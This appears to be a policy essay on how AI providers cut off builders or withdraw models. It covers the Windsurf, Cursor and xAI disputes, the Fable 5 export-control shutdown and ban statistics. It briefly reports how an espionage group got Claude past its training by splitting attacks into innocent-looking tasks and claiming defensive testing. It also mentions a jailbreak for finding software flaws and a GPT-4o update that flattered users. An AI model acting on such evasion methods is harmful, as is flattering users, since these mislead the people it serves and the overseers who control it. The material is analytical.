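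Auto-GPT suggests that convenient API features speed up skilled builders only a little, because they can quickly replace a missing one. The features probably speed up beginners more. But beginners' agents are also the most likely to benefit from a provider's limits and monitoring, so having more of them may be acceptable if the provider actually uses its better view of what they do.

Hosting would be a much stronger lever if the provider offered some capability only through its hosted agents. A provider could first offer its best model only inside a hosted agent with a limit on unsupervised steps, then open the model to outside harnesses after studying what the hosted agents did. Customers who use Mythos only through Claude Security already have a similar arrangement for finding software flaws. But Anthropic made Fable 5 available in outside harnesses from its first day, so builders could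 use its greater autonomy immediately.

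## Cutting off one customer

Revoking a customer's access blocks all of its requests, including those nobody objects to, whereas a safety classifier blocks certain requests from everyone. Revocation is technically the simplest lever a provider has. Once the provider stops accepting an agent's credential, the agent fails at its next step. The builder keeps its harness, its tools and any memory stored on its own machines, and can connect them to another model.

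### Keys, accounts, companies and owners

An API key is the smallest thing a provider can revoke. A builder usually has several, perhaps one for each product, and disabling one stops only the software that uses it. Providers often do this to help the builder. Anthropic, for example, deactivates keys that turn up in public code on GitHub, where a thief could copy them. Losing a key doesn't stop a builder who wants to carry on, because they can create a new one from the same account within a minute.

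Closing a customer's account disables all of its keys, so if a company runs a harmless refund agent and a forbidden agent on the same account, both stop working.

Cutting off a whole company takes more work. Employees may have personal accounts, a subsidiary may have its own contract, and some staff may use the model inside another company's product. The provider has to find this access with the same imperfect evidence it uses to link fraudulent accounts, or ask other companies to find it.

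A provider can also exclude every company with a certain owner. Enforcing such a rule requires corporate records more than traffic data, and a builder can lose access even if its agents haven't changed. Large custom contracts can cover this with a change-of-control clause, which lets one party cancel if someone buys the other.

How much warning a builder gets depends on the contract and the reason for the cutoff. In 2025, Anthropic's standard commercial terms required 30 days' notice if the company just wanted to end the relationship. If it reasonably believed that a customer was breaking its rules, it could suspend access immediately and promised only reasonable efforts to give notice. Immediate suspension makes sense for a dangerous agent, which could do more harm during a notice period. But a builder wrongly suspected of breaking the rules may also get little or no warning.

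Appeals mainly help when the provider has made a factual mistake. For example, a builder can show that its agent never sent the spam a classifier attributed to it. A builder that loses access because of who owns it usually has no factual error to dispute, so it has to negotiate, find a new owner or move to another model.

### The routes that stay open

Ending a direct contract closes only one route to the model. The builder may have a separate account with a cloud host, and its users may have their own keys. When OpenAI prepared to stop supplying Cursor, it published a guide to using its models there. Developers could enter their own OpenAI key or connect through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure or a compatible gateway. They could also install OpenAI's Codex extension, which runs inside Cursor and accepts a ChatGPT subscription.

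These routes would have replaced only part of what Cursor was losing. A developer's own key works in Cursor's local chat and agent features, but not in its cloud and background agents, automations, command-line tool or API, because Cursor supplies or selects the models for those. The cutoff would therefore have affected background agents, which work while the developer does something else, more than agents on the developer's own computer. But this was a side effect of Cursor's product design, which Cursor could have changed.

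OpenAI would probably not have published such a guide if it had thought Cursor's agents were dangerous. The guide makes more sense if OpenAI objected to the company that held the contract, not to the agents. Even then, own-key access would have been an imperfect solution, because Cursor's software would still have received the models' outputs.

To close the other routes as well, a provider would have to get cloud hosts and gateways to refuse the builder, and would have to forbid its own customers from using their keys in the builder's product. It could write both rules fairly easily, but enforcing them would be harder, because the host may not let the provider see its traffic and an honest customer's request can look the same whichever coding tool sends it.

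### Windsurf and its prospective owner

In early June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply to Windsurf, a coding tool that competed with Claude Code. Windsurf lost nearly all the capacity it bought from Anthropic for three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the "thinking" version of 3.7. Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive, said the company had received less than five days' notice. The company's own announcement, now published as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), put it at less than a week. (Mohan later moved to Google, where he ended up defending the sudden Antigravity bans.)

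Windsurf had some Claude capacity from other hosts, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice. It removed direct access to the three models for free and trial users, who could still use them with their own Anthropic keys. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter and recommended it as a strong alternative. Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's newer model, remained available in Windsurf only through users' own keys.

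According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the company cut Windsurf's access mainly because OpenAI was likely to buy Windsurf. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI planned to acquire it for about $3 billion. Kaplan thought it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned Anthropic's limited computing power and its preference for lasting partnerships. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

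The takeover fell through in July. Windsurf's leaders went to Google, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced on July 14 that it was buying the rest of the company. By July 16 all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, while free users still needed their own keys.

This comes close to a natural experiment. Windsurf's agent was much the same in June and July, and its customers still wanted Claude, but OpenAI was no longer about to buy the company. Anthropic was also adding capacity from Amazon at the time, which may have helped, but a gradual increase in supply doesn't explain why access returned two days after Cognition's announcement. None of Anthropic's stated reasons concerned what Windsurf's agent could do.

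### Rival developers

On August 1, 2025, Anthropic said it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety-related prompts, including some about self-harm and defamation. Anthropic also objected that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms, which ban using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard industry practice.

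Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse understood this exception to cover OpenAI. But The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reported that Anthropic hadn't clarified whether OpenAI would qualify.

The exception is sensible but hard to police. A developer might send Claude 1,000 coding problems to check whether its own model is safe to release, or to see where that model needs more training. The requests could be identical, and the same results could serve both purposes. Anthropic would have to rely on what OpenAI told it, or on evidence other than the requests, such as its knowledge that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code.

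That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's public models for signs of misalignment, and they published the results later in August. A complete cutoff would have made such work harder to repeat. OpenAI called the decision disappointing but did not restrict Anthropic's access to its own API in return. It released GPT-5 on August 7, six days after the announcement, so the revocation evidently did not delay the launch.

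Anthropic applied a much broader rule in early September 2025. It already refused to serve customers in China and some other countries, but companies there could get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The new rule excluded any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region Anthropic didn't serve, wherever the organisation operated. Anthropic argued that such companies could face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also worried that they would use Claude for military purposes or distil it into competing models.

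An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That makes it hard to dismiss the rule as a way to make money, although weakening future competitors also has commercial value. The rule led ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to remove Claude from the international version of its coding tool Trae in November.

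The ownership rule treats a dangerous agent and a harmless one alike if they have the same owner. It also depends on builders giving their real identity. The distillation campaigns against Claude used fraudulent accounts, so an ownership rule could not stop them without better detection.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost access by a different route. In January 2026 its staff found that Claude models had stopped responding in Cursor. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told them in a memo that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. Other Cursor customers kept Claude. Anthropic could thus exclude one company's staff from a product it didn't own, but probably only with help from Cursor, which knew which accounts belonged to xAI.

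Wu expected the loss to hurt productivity but also to push xAI to develop its own coding product and models. The company soon had both. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February and agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion. In July, xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, and Cursor released a model together, Grok 4.5. Cutting off a rival gives it a reason to develop a replacement, though it would be too much to credit Anthropic's restriction with the Cursor acquisition.

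### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). On August 28, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on November 12. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and OpenAI said it was giving the maximum notice the contract allowed, which came to 76 days. Cursor could keep the models it already had until the cutoff, but OpenAI would not supply new ones, including its forthcoming Astra model.

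OpenAI said that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. IDC pointed out that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models. IDC thought the underlying risk was distillation, because Cursor could give the owner of Grok a large stream of OpenAI's outputs on debugging, code review and tool use.

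OpenAI also said it had "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra as AI became more capable. This is the part of the notice closest to a safety argument, but OpenAI didn't name any dangerous use of Cursor or any test that Cursor's agents had failed.

Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, was more conciliatory and said Cursor was talking to OpenAI. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*, he said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" for its business. He also said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of user traffic.

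Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Anthropic reacted within hours by promising more computing power for Claude in Cursor. This seems inconsistent with its earlier decisions. Anthropic had thought it odd to supply a coding tool that OpenAI might buy, and it had cut off xAI's staff in January, yet it now increased supply to a coding tool owned by the same group as xAI. IDC suggested that Anthropic valued its access to SpaceX's computing power more than it feared competition from Cursor and Grok. If so, a provider's need for chips can decide who gets its model, and a builder with something to trade can avoid restrictions that apply to smaller builders.

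OpenAI extended the November 12 deadline, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. By then SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build, and the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a republished Reuters report, says the agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI also said it had improved its own safeguards.

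### Did the threat win safeguards?

The Windsurf dispute ended when the prospective owner changed. Cursor's owner stayed the same, but OpenAI resumed full supply after the two companies agreed on new terms. OpenAI therefore seems to have used the threat of a cutoff to bargain for better protection, rather than only wanting to keep its models out of a rival's product.

The timing supports this reading. OpenAI complained that it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms, and 96 days later it had stronger terms. SpaceX also had a good reason to settle, because OpenAI began withholding new models immediately. A coding tool can manage for a while with older models, but it becomes less attractive each time a competitor gets a better one. Withholding models was probably a more effective threat than the November deadline, which OpenAI was willing to move.

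There are other explanations, though. With only about 5% of Cursor's traffic at stake and Anthropic offering more capacity, OpenAI had limited power over SpaceX. OpenAI was also giving up revenue and a popular outlet for its models, so it had its own reasons to return. OpenAI also credited "important technical progress" by both teams. If it had found better ways to stop distillation on its own, it may have needed fewer promises from SpaceX than in August.

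The public record doesn't show how much each of these mattered. Neither company has published the agreement or its financial terms. It is unclear whether SpaceX must keep OpenAI's outputs away from the people who train Grok, who would check this, and what would happen after a breach. "Technical progress" could mean anything from separate data storage to filters on what the models reveal. Outsiders also can't tell how much stronger the new protections are than those in the old contract, or whether OpenAI has kept the right to cancel again.

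OpenAI probably gained something from the threat, because SpaceX accepted restrictions that OpenAI considered stronger, and OpenAI is unlikely to have got them without putting the contract in doubt. But the known protections concern the use of models and outputs, which is consistent with OpenAI fearing distillation. Neither company has announced any limit on how long Grok Build's agents may run or what they may do without approval.

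A provider could use the same method to ask for such limits. OpenAI says its custom contracts are partly meant to ensure that an integration "provides for safety at scale". A provider could, for example, offer a builder its next model only if the builder's background agents ask a person before deleting data. This would suit pacing better than an outright cutoff, since the builder could regain access by adding the safeguard. It would work best with large builders that have a contract to renegotiate, and the provider would need a way to check that the builder had kept its promise.

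### A rifle and an espionage campaign

A case from January 2025 contrasts most clearly with these commercial disputes. An engineer who posted videos under the name STS 3D had built a motorised rifle mount and connected it to OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets software hold a spoken conversation with a model. In one video, the engineer told the system that they were under attack from the front left and front right. The rifle turned and fired, apparently with blanks, and a synthetic voice offered further help.

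OpenAI cut the engineer off for violating its existing policies, which prohibited using its services to develop weapons or to automate certain systems that can affect personal safety. The company told Futurism that it had identified the violation and ordered the engineer to stop before the publication contacted it.

Revocation suited this case because there was one identifiable builder, a popular video showed the device, and OpenAI lost almost no revenue by refusing to supply it. The decision depended on what the device did, so a new owner or a larger payment would presumably not have changed it. Most builders of dangerous agents leave less public evidence. If the engineer had never posted the video, OpenAI would have seen only spoken commands and aiming instructions, which might have looked like a game.

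The engineer also kept the rifle, the motors and the code. The model's job was to turn a spoken sentence into a few movements, which other models could also do. OpenAI's decision ended its own involvement but could not by itself stop the project.

A more typical dangerous agent appeared in September 2025, when Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built a system around Claude Code that attacked about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The group got past Claude's training by splitting the operation into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be doing defensive security tests.

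Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them. The bans were clearly for safety, and they stopped an agent much more autonomous than the rifle. But the agent had already begun breaking into networks, and closing the accounts could not undo the thefts. The attackers could also try again with new accounts or another model.

Both cases concerned misuse that the rules already banned, so neither is quite pacing. OpenAI did not plan to allow voice-controlled rifles after testing, and Anthropic did not plan to allow automated espionage once its safeguards improved. The builder of a new, untested agent usually hasn't broken any rule. A provider could still end that builder's contract, but this would mostly help the builder's competitors unless the provider also cut off everyone else with a similar agent.

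### When the law limits a refusal to supply

Competition law gives providers considerable freedom to choose their customers. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in Colgate (1919) that a business may generally refuse to deal with anyone, as long as it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. The main exception comes from Aspen Skiing (1985). A company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell lift tickets to this rival even at the full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, partly because it seemed willing to lose money to harm the smaller one. In Trinko (2004), the Court described Aspen Skiing as at or near the outer limit of liability.

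Windsurf's complaint resembles Aspen Skiing in that Anthropic ended an existing relationship with a competitor of its own coding product that was willing to pay. But Windsurf could offer its users Gemini 2.5 Pro the same week. Without evidence that Anthropic had monopoly power or was likely to gain it, the resemblance would do little to help Windsurf in court.

European law also applies only to dominant companies, but it gives them somewhat heavier duties. Under the Court of Justice's 1998 Bronner judgment, a refusal to supply is illegal if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the customer, the supply is indispensable to the customer's business, and the refusal has no objective justification. A builder who can switch to another strong model would struggle to show that any one model is indispensable.

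A ruling from February 2025 may make this easier. Google had refused to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car displays. The Court held that when a dominant company has developed a platform for other companies to use, refusing access can be unlawful even if access isn't indispensable. The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity. A model API is plausibly such a platform, since it exists for outside builders to use. Courts may not agree, and a builder would still have to prove that the provider was dominant.

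If a provider became dominant, it could justify cutting off a dangerous agent on safety grounds, but it would have to be consistent. It would have trouble defending the cutoff if its own agent posed the same risk, or if it ignored that risk in the products of friendlier customers. Competition law would then favour something like pacing over selective revocation, because a rule that applies to every comparable agent until that agent passes a test is much easier to defend.

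Separate European rules on cloud services give builders little help when a provider cuts them off. Since September 2025, cloud customers have been able to leave a provider on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days, and from January 2027 the provider can't charge for the move. No court has decided whether a model API counts as a cloud service under these rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) identifies a larger gap in the rules, which don't protect a customer when the provider ends the service.

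The law is stricter when providers act together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could probably each lawfully decide on their own to refuse a certain builder. But if they agreed to refuse it, they could face a claim of an illegal group boycott in the United States, or of an anticompetitive agreement in Europe, even if none of them was dominant. They could argue that the agreement was necessary for safety, but American courts in particular have been reluctant to accept public safety as a defence for restricting competition. Sharing technical evidence about an attacker is much safer legally than agreeing on whom to supply.

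Cutoffs are awkward to use for pacing. A cutoff by one provider is easy to defend because the builder can switch to another, but for the same reason it may not delay the builder much. A joint cutoff would delay the builder for longer, but the providers would probably want explicit government permission first.

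## Withdrawing a model from every customer

A provider can withdraw a model from everyone without identifying particular builders, and no builder can negotiate an exemption. Most such withdrawals are planned retirements of old models, announced weeks or months ahead. But in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models within hours, to comply with a US government order.

### Planned retirement

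In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave more than six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but has given about two for recent models. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models and three for specialised versions, though its schedule lists only three months for GPT-4.1. It may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice.

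A host can drop a model before its provider does. On July 31, 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would stop offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 1. Anthropic kept the model on its own API until November 30.

Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones. It gives builders notice so they can test a replacement, which is usually more capable. For example, it recommends that builders on Opus 4.5, which it will retire in January 2027, move to Opus 5.5. Retirement tends to work against pacing, because an agent tested on the old model keeps the same tools and permissions when it moves to a stronger one. The new model may have better safeguards, but the builder has to retest the agent to know whether it is safer.

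### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive covering both models. The directive barred access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

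Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, although the directive did not tell it to cut off Americans. Its statement that evening said only that it had to do so to ensure compliance. On June 30 Anthropic explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Billing details don't reliably identify foreign users either, because an American company's account may serve engineers of many nationalities. OpenAI's organisation verification would have the same problem, since one person's ID can cover a whole organisation.

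The problem is harder when people use the model through a builder's product. The shop using the refund agent may not know its customers' nationalities, and Anthropic knows even less about them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might need controls on API calls, internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a restricted model. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to get thousands of builders to check their users' nationalities in one evening.

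Anthropic might have been able to keep serving a few customers who could vouch for everyone with access. But a mistake could have broken export law, so its safest choice was to shut the model down for everyone. The full shutdown also drew more complaints about the order than a partial one would have, which may have helped Anthropic's case for getting it lifted.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

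Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It later identified the source as the report by Amazon researchers who had got the model to find software flaws. By the evening of June 12, the government had given only verbal evidence. Anthropic described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

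Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In later tests, it found that these models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought that narrower jailbreaks were unavoidable for any provider. It objected that recalling a model over one, the standard the government seemed to be applying, would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied across the industry.

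This reply is strong for the particular technique, because taking Fable 5 offline did little to stop attackers from finding those flaws if Opus 4.8, which stayed online, could find them too. But officials could reasonably have worried about what else might get past the same safeguards, since Fable 5's underlying model was much better at cyberattacks than Opus 4.8. Anthropic answered that the technique had reached only the classifiers' safety margin.

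The account of the government's reasoning also comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an interest in making that reasoning look weak. Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. The Pentagon had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026).

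### What happened to agents already running

The developer and blogger Willison (2026) ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at 8:50 pm Eastern time, but his calls kept succeeding until 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived.

The failed call returned a "not found" error with a message to use Opus 4.8 instead. Builders get the same type of error when they call a retired model. Anthropic passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a classifier flags it on Fable 5, but it did not do so here, so the outcome depended on the harness. A harness with a list of fallback models could send the same conversation to Opus 4.8 and carry on within seconds. Without such a list, the agent stopped partway through its task. If a refund agent had paid a customer but not yet recorded the payment, restarting the job from the beginning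 could have paid the customer twice.

The withdrawal also cut off access to the model through other companies. AWS told customers at 9:26 pm that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). As an American company, AWS must also follow export rules, so its cooperation doesn't prove that a host would act as quickly on a provider's request alone. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day but kept the older Claude models. The web hosting company Netlify reported at 4:25 the next morning that requests to Fable 5 through its gateway were failing, as recorded in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Some of its customers' agents had probably been getting errors all night.

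Four minutes after Willison lost access, Anthropic reported a rise in errors on Opus 4.8. Agents falling back from Fable 5 could have overloaded it. But IsDown's incident list shows similar trouble with Opus 4.8 on three other days in the previous two weeks, so the timing may be a coincidence.

Companies with strict rules had to do more than change a model's name. Greenberg Traurig advised them to check whether the replacement met their commitments to customers and their own validation procedures. It also told them to look for aliases and fallback rules that might still send an agent's requests to a suspended model.

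OpenRouter's traffic gives a rough idea of where builders went. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on the gateway's daily data, found that Anthropic's share of input tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of June 9–15 to 17.6% in the week of June 23–29. Anthropic's volume fell only about 5%, from 5.95 trillion to 5.63 trillion tokens, while total traffic grew.

The post called this a migration away from Anthropic, but its figures suggest a smaller effect. Anthropic's models received about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable 5 came out, and their traffic during the suspension was still more than a fifth higher. Many builders must have kept using older Claude models, whether or not they had tried Fable 5.

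GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, gained the most traffic, rising from about 63 billion tokens a day to about 330 billion. But on June 16–17 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model that was good at coding and would have attracted builders anyway. OpenRouter's totals don't distinguish builders who came for the new model from those who had lost Fable 5. They also leave out everyone who used Claude directly or through a cloud host.

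An agent that moved from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8 lost only the abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. Withdrawing a model would therefore stop a dangerous new kind of agent if the agent worked only on that model. If it also worked on the previous model, the provider would have to withdraw both.

### The letter and the terms of return

On June 14 more than 100 cybersecurity and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the ban. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the suspension shortened security teams' head start, since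 they had been using Mythos models to find flaws before attackers got similar tools.

Unlike Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos, the order applied to both attackers and defenders. The letter may have added pressure, but the government kept the controls in place for another 16 days and lifted them after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned before the public version, Fable 5. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that GovConWire described as operating and defending critical infrastructure. Anthropic knew who these customers were, but it knew almost nothing about most people using Fable 5. A provider that has already vetted its customers can restore access selectively.

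The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. The main technical change was the new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. That assessment makes it harder to see why the old safeguards had justified a shutdown.

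Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test them and their safeguards before release. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments extended existing work and others were new. Anthropic did not say which promises, if any, the government had made a condition of lifting the controls.

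Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have shortened the dispute, or at least clarified what the two sides disagreed about.

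### A provider's lever in a government's hands

Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Because Anthropic had kept the weights, the government could withdraw the model from customers around the world, including those in allied countries, by ordering one company to do it. It did not need access to Anthropic's servers. An order could not have recalled an open-weight model in the same way.

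A government can also get a provider to hold back a model without issuing a formal order. In late June, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the authorities. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* attributes this to Reuters. The wider release followed in July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Delaying a launch does much less damage than withdrawing a model, because no one has yet built an agent that depends on the delayed model.

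Government control can make providers less willing to cooperate. An anonymous cyber lawyer asked Bloomberg Government why a developer would volunteer for government testing if a disputed result could lead to a shutdown. The same worry applies to outside research, because the Amazon report led to the suspension. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

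### Could a provider do this on its own judgement?

A provider could do the technical work of June 12 without a government's involvement. OpenAI's retirement policy allows shorter notice for "safety or compliance concerns". Anthropic's retirement page promises 60 days' notice and lists no such exception, but it seems very unlikely that the company would leave a catastrophically dangerous model online for two months to keep that promise.

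Providers' reluctance to withdraw a model is a bigger obstacle. If a provider withdraws its best model and its competitors don't, it loses revenue and customers' trust. Anthropic made clear that it would not have chosen to recall Fable 5 over this jailbreak. It would probably have kept the model running while it trained the new classifier. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using against power grids or banks, Anthropic plans to start "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the danger. It doesn't say whether those could include taking the model offline.

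OpenAI has withdrawn a released version of a model on its own judgement, though with much less disruption. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began rolling the update back three days later, because the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI later acknowledged that the flattery raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health. ChatGPT's users got the previous version back, and few builders' agents depended on a version that was only days old. Withdrawing a model would be a much harder choice if it had been on the API for six months and thousands of agents were using it for jobs the previous model couldn't do.

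## How often the levers have been used, and for what reasons

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), compared with 1.45 million in the previous half-year. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, and outsiders can't tell how many of the accounts ran an agent. The total therefore doesn't show that most of the bans stopped dangerous agents, which would be strong evidence for the third premise, that providers have safety reasons and act on them.

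### What a ban count measures

Anthropic's reported bans fell from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to 690,000 in the next six months (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). Both times, Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy. It has since added its consumer terms, commercial terms and rules on supported regions to that description. The recent totals can therefore include people who did nothing harmful but signed up from an unsupported region. Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of bans, or it may just be describing the same ones more fully.

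Part of the increase is probably due to growth in the number of customers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

The ban figures count accounts, and one operator can have thousands of them. Anthropic found a single proxy network reselling access to Claude with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Such networks replace each banned account with a new one, so the ban count rises when bans fail to keep an operator out. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* describes reports of whole organisations losing Claude at once, and Anthropic doesn't explain whether it would count that as one ban or one per employee.

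About 3.5% of the bans in early 2026 led to an appeal. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11%. In late 2025 it received 52,000 appeals and reversed only 1,700 bans, about 3%. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) concluded that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than miss one offender, and assumed without evidence that most of those who appealed were heavy users and developers. The reversals are better read as a rough minimum for the number of mistaken bans. Someone running 20,000 fake accounts has little reason to appeal, but some honest customers must also have given up and gone elsewhere.

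No published ban figure separates API builders from people who chat with Claude. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated usage policy violations, unsupported locations and breaches of the terms of service as reasons for a ban, but gives no numbers for them. Anthropic's transparency report under the EU's Digital Services Act covers only certain features of the Claude.ai app. Some of the banned accounts must have belonged to API customers, since the proxy networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and cloud hosts.

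According to Anthropic's filing to go public, customers it identified as breaking its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Free accounts contribute nothing to this figure, so it reflects heavy users much more than the ban count does. Anthropic didn't say who these customers were, so they could be resellers, distillers or ordinary builders.

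The estimate covers revenue from before Anthropic limited or ended these customers' access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) adds that Anthropic expanded its enforcement in August and September and warned investors that this could slow its growth. So the company enforces some rules at a cost to itself, though these may not be safety rules.

### What OpenAI and Google disclose

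OpenAI mostly counts networks. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 since February 2024. Their activities included scams, cyberattacks, covert influence campaigns and attempts by authoritarian governments to control people. A network might have a handful of accounts or thousands, so this number can't be compared with Anthropic's.

The cases OpenAI published in 2026 mainly concern people using ChatGPT. They include two clusters of accounts from China in June, described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, and one from Russia in August. In October OpenAI banned a Russian and an Iranian cluster. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an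 unknown superior.

Some of these groups automated their work without necessarily running agents on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. ChatGPT helped write the software, which could then run without it. A fake dating agency described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) came closer to being a builder, because it combined manual prompts with an automated chatbot to trap young men in Indonesia.

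OpenAI's highest ban counts come from its campaign against distillation. It has been banning thousands of linked accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, and the number rose markedly in the summer, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

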